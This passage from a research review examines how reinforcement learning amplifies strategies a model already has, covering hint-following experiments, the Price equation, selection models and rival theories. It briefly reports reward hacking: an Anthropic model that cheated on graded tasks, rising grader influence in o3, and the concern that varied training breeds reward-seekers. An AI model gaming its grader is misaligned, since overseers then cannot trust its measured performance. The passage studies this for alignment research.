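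The clearest test of hitchhiking comes from the same paper. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on four-option arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D," but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the training hints were right, then measured how much a wrong hint changed the model's answers.

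| Share of training hints that were right | Effect of a wrong hint after training |
|---|---|
| No hints, 10% or 25% | Close to none |
| 50%, 75% or 90% | The model followed almost every wrong hint |

Each run had only 100 updates, with 16 questions in each. The Price equation accounted for the changes to within about 3 percentage points.

When half the hints were correct, following them would earn half the available reward, while doing the arithmetic correctly would earn all of it. The data were therefore enough to identify arithmetic as the right strategy, but in a short training run the model still learned to follow hints. This is probably because it had to answer with a single letter, and a model this small can't do much arithmetic without writing out the steps. Following the hint was easy and beat guessing, which earns 25%.

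In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, while training it on word problems. They updated only the layers after the one they were measuring, so the second term of the Price equation was zero. Features associated with correct answers before training generally became more active, while those associated with wrong answers generally became less active. The changes levelled off after three to five steps, although accuracy continued to improve. The predicted and measured changes at each step had a correlation of 0.98.

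The Price equation is an identity, so it holds for any training method. To calculate ω, the researchers needed the model from both before and after the update. The close agreement shows that they could estimate the terms accurately from samples. As they acknowledge, it doesn't show that anyone can forecast how a trait will change over a whole run. The finding about correlations before training is closer to a forecast, but it predicts only the direction of a change, not its size.

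Apollo Research reports that it verified its decomposition across several reinforcement learning pipelines. But a decomposition, like the Price equation, can accurately account for past changes without showing that a particular forecast, such as the one about varied training, is correct.

Evidence that the starting model matters is stronger. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) found in *Echo Chamber* that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours learned in pretraining. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 29 mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, so training had mostly made existing solutions more frequent, as the selection models assume.

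Longer training may do more than this. When Du and colleagues continued another run for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, the share of problems answered correctly, regardless of format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They consider this a modest but real gain in reasoning. A mathematical model with a fixed list of strategies cannot represent new ones that appear during training, although *Physics of RL* does allow existing ones to improve.

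*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) varied how often a strategy appeared in the text a model first learned from. The text described games in which a key usually works but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. When 1 in 23 decisions in the text was a switch, 9 of 10 reinforcement learning runs with small groups of samples learned to switch at the right times, even though most rewarded games involved the key. Training closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. When switches were rarer in the text, training strengthened the model's existing habit, and the model performed worse than before.

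These results support the idea that a strategy needs to be common enough at the start for training to find it. Above that threshold, the models moved towards the better choice rather than the more familiar one, so the results don't support a simple version of "the rich get richer". The experiment doesn't test what happens between strategies with equal rewards, because its two choices had different rewards.

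Geodesic cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues that comes closer to the equal-reward case. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of transcripts, so that each model began reinforcement learning as a known mixture of policies. Training then produced changes similar to those in Geodesic's simulation of aligned and misaligned motives. But they built these mixtures deliberately, and the motives in an ordinary chatbot may not be as clearly separated.

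The prediction about varied tasks has less support. Højmark and colleagues measured a rising influence of the grader in o3, which is compatible with the prediction, but they didn't vary the range of tasks. *Physics of RL* proposes a direct test. Researchers would take a model for which reasoning about the grader is useful on many tasks, fine-tune it to reason about the grader more often, and then train copies on different numbers of tasks. If the prediction is right, copies trained on more tasks should become reward-seekers even if they start out reasoning about the grader less often.

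### What the models need to know

The selection models answer a different question from the identifiability theorems, and they need more information to do it.

| | Identifiability theorems | Selection models |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training | Unlimited data | Any number of steps |
| What one has to know | The data each possible reward would generate | Each strategy's starting share and average reward |
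| What one learns | Which candidates remain possible | How common each candidate becomes |
| What they mostly leave out | The learner | Features that strategies share |

The selection models and the infinite-data theorems agree where they overlap. If goodness and approval earn the same reward on every training task, the outcome in the selection models depends on the starting shares, which are an inductive bias of the kind that Skalse and Abate's theorem covers. If approval earns more, the data favour it, and both models of training eventually converge on it. The models also give the convergence time, which can be 28 time units or several thousand, depending on the update rule.

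The starting shares are hard to measure because the two motives may produce identical answers to checkable questions. Without a separate test that distinguishes the motives, researchers cannot know the 4 to 1 ratio in the example or the mixture at the end of training.

What should count as one strategy is also unclear. Redwood Research, whose behavioural selection model underlies *Physics of RL*, defines a motivation as a pattern in the network that "votes" for actions predicted to bring about some result. Several motivations can be active at once, and none has to be a long-term goal. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) adds that motives can be nested. For example, a model might please its grader in order to help its developers, and whether to count this as goodness or approval-seeking depends on the purpose of the count.

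Each strategy's share can also vary with the prompt. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to use different strategies from the pretraining data for different problems, instead of one for all of them. The Anthropic model that cheated on graded tasks behaved well elsewhere, which suggests that a model's motives can also vary with the prompt.

The models' most serious simplification is to treat strategies as separate units, each with its own score. In a network, strategies share parameters, so an update to one can change others. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* reports a run in which the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. In a softmax model with a separate score for each decision, an untried option can gain probability only if others lose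 it, and nothing learned under another rule could affect it. *Physics of RL* allows for some of this by letting skills transfer between tasks, but it assumes that improving at doing a task directly does not affect skill at reward-seeking.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) offers a rival theory that starts from the network's parameters. It predicts that training moves from simple policies that fall well short of the best possible reward to more complex ones that come closer to it. Under this theory, training could favor a strategy early on because it is simple, even if it was rare at the start. The researchers found the predicted stages in a gridworld, a small simulated environment made of squares. Reward improved in sudden steps as the policy became more complex.
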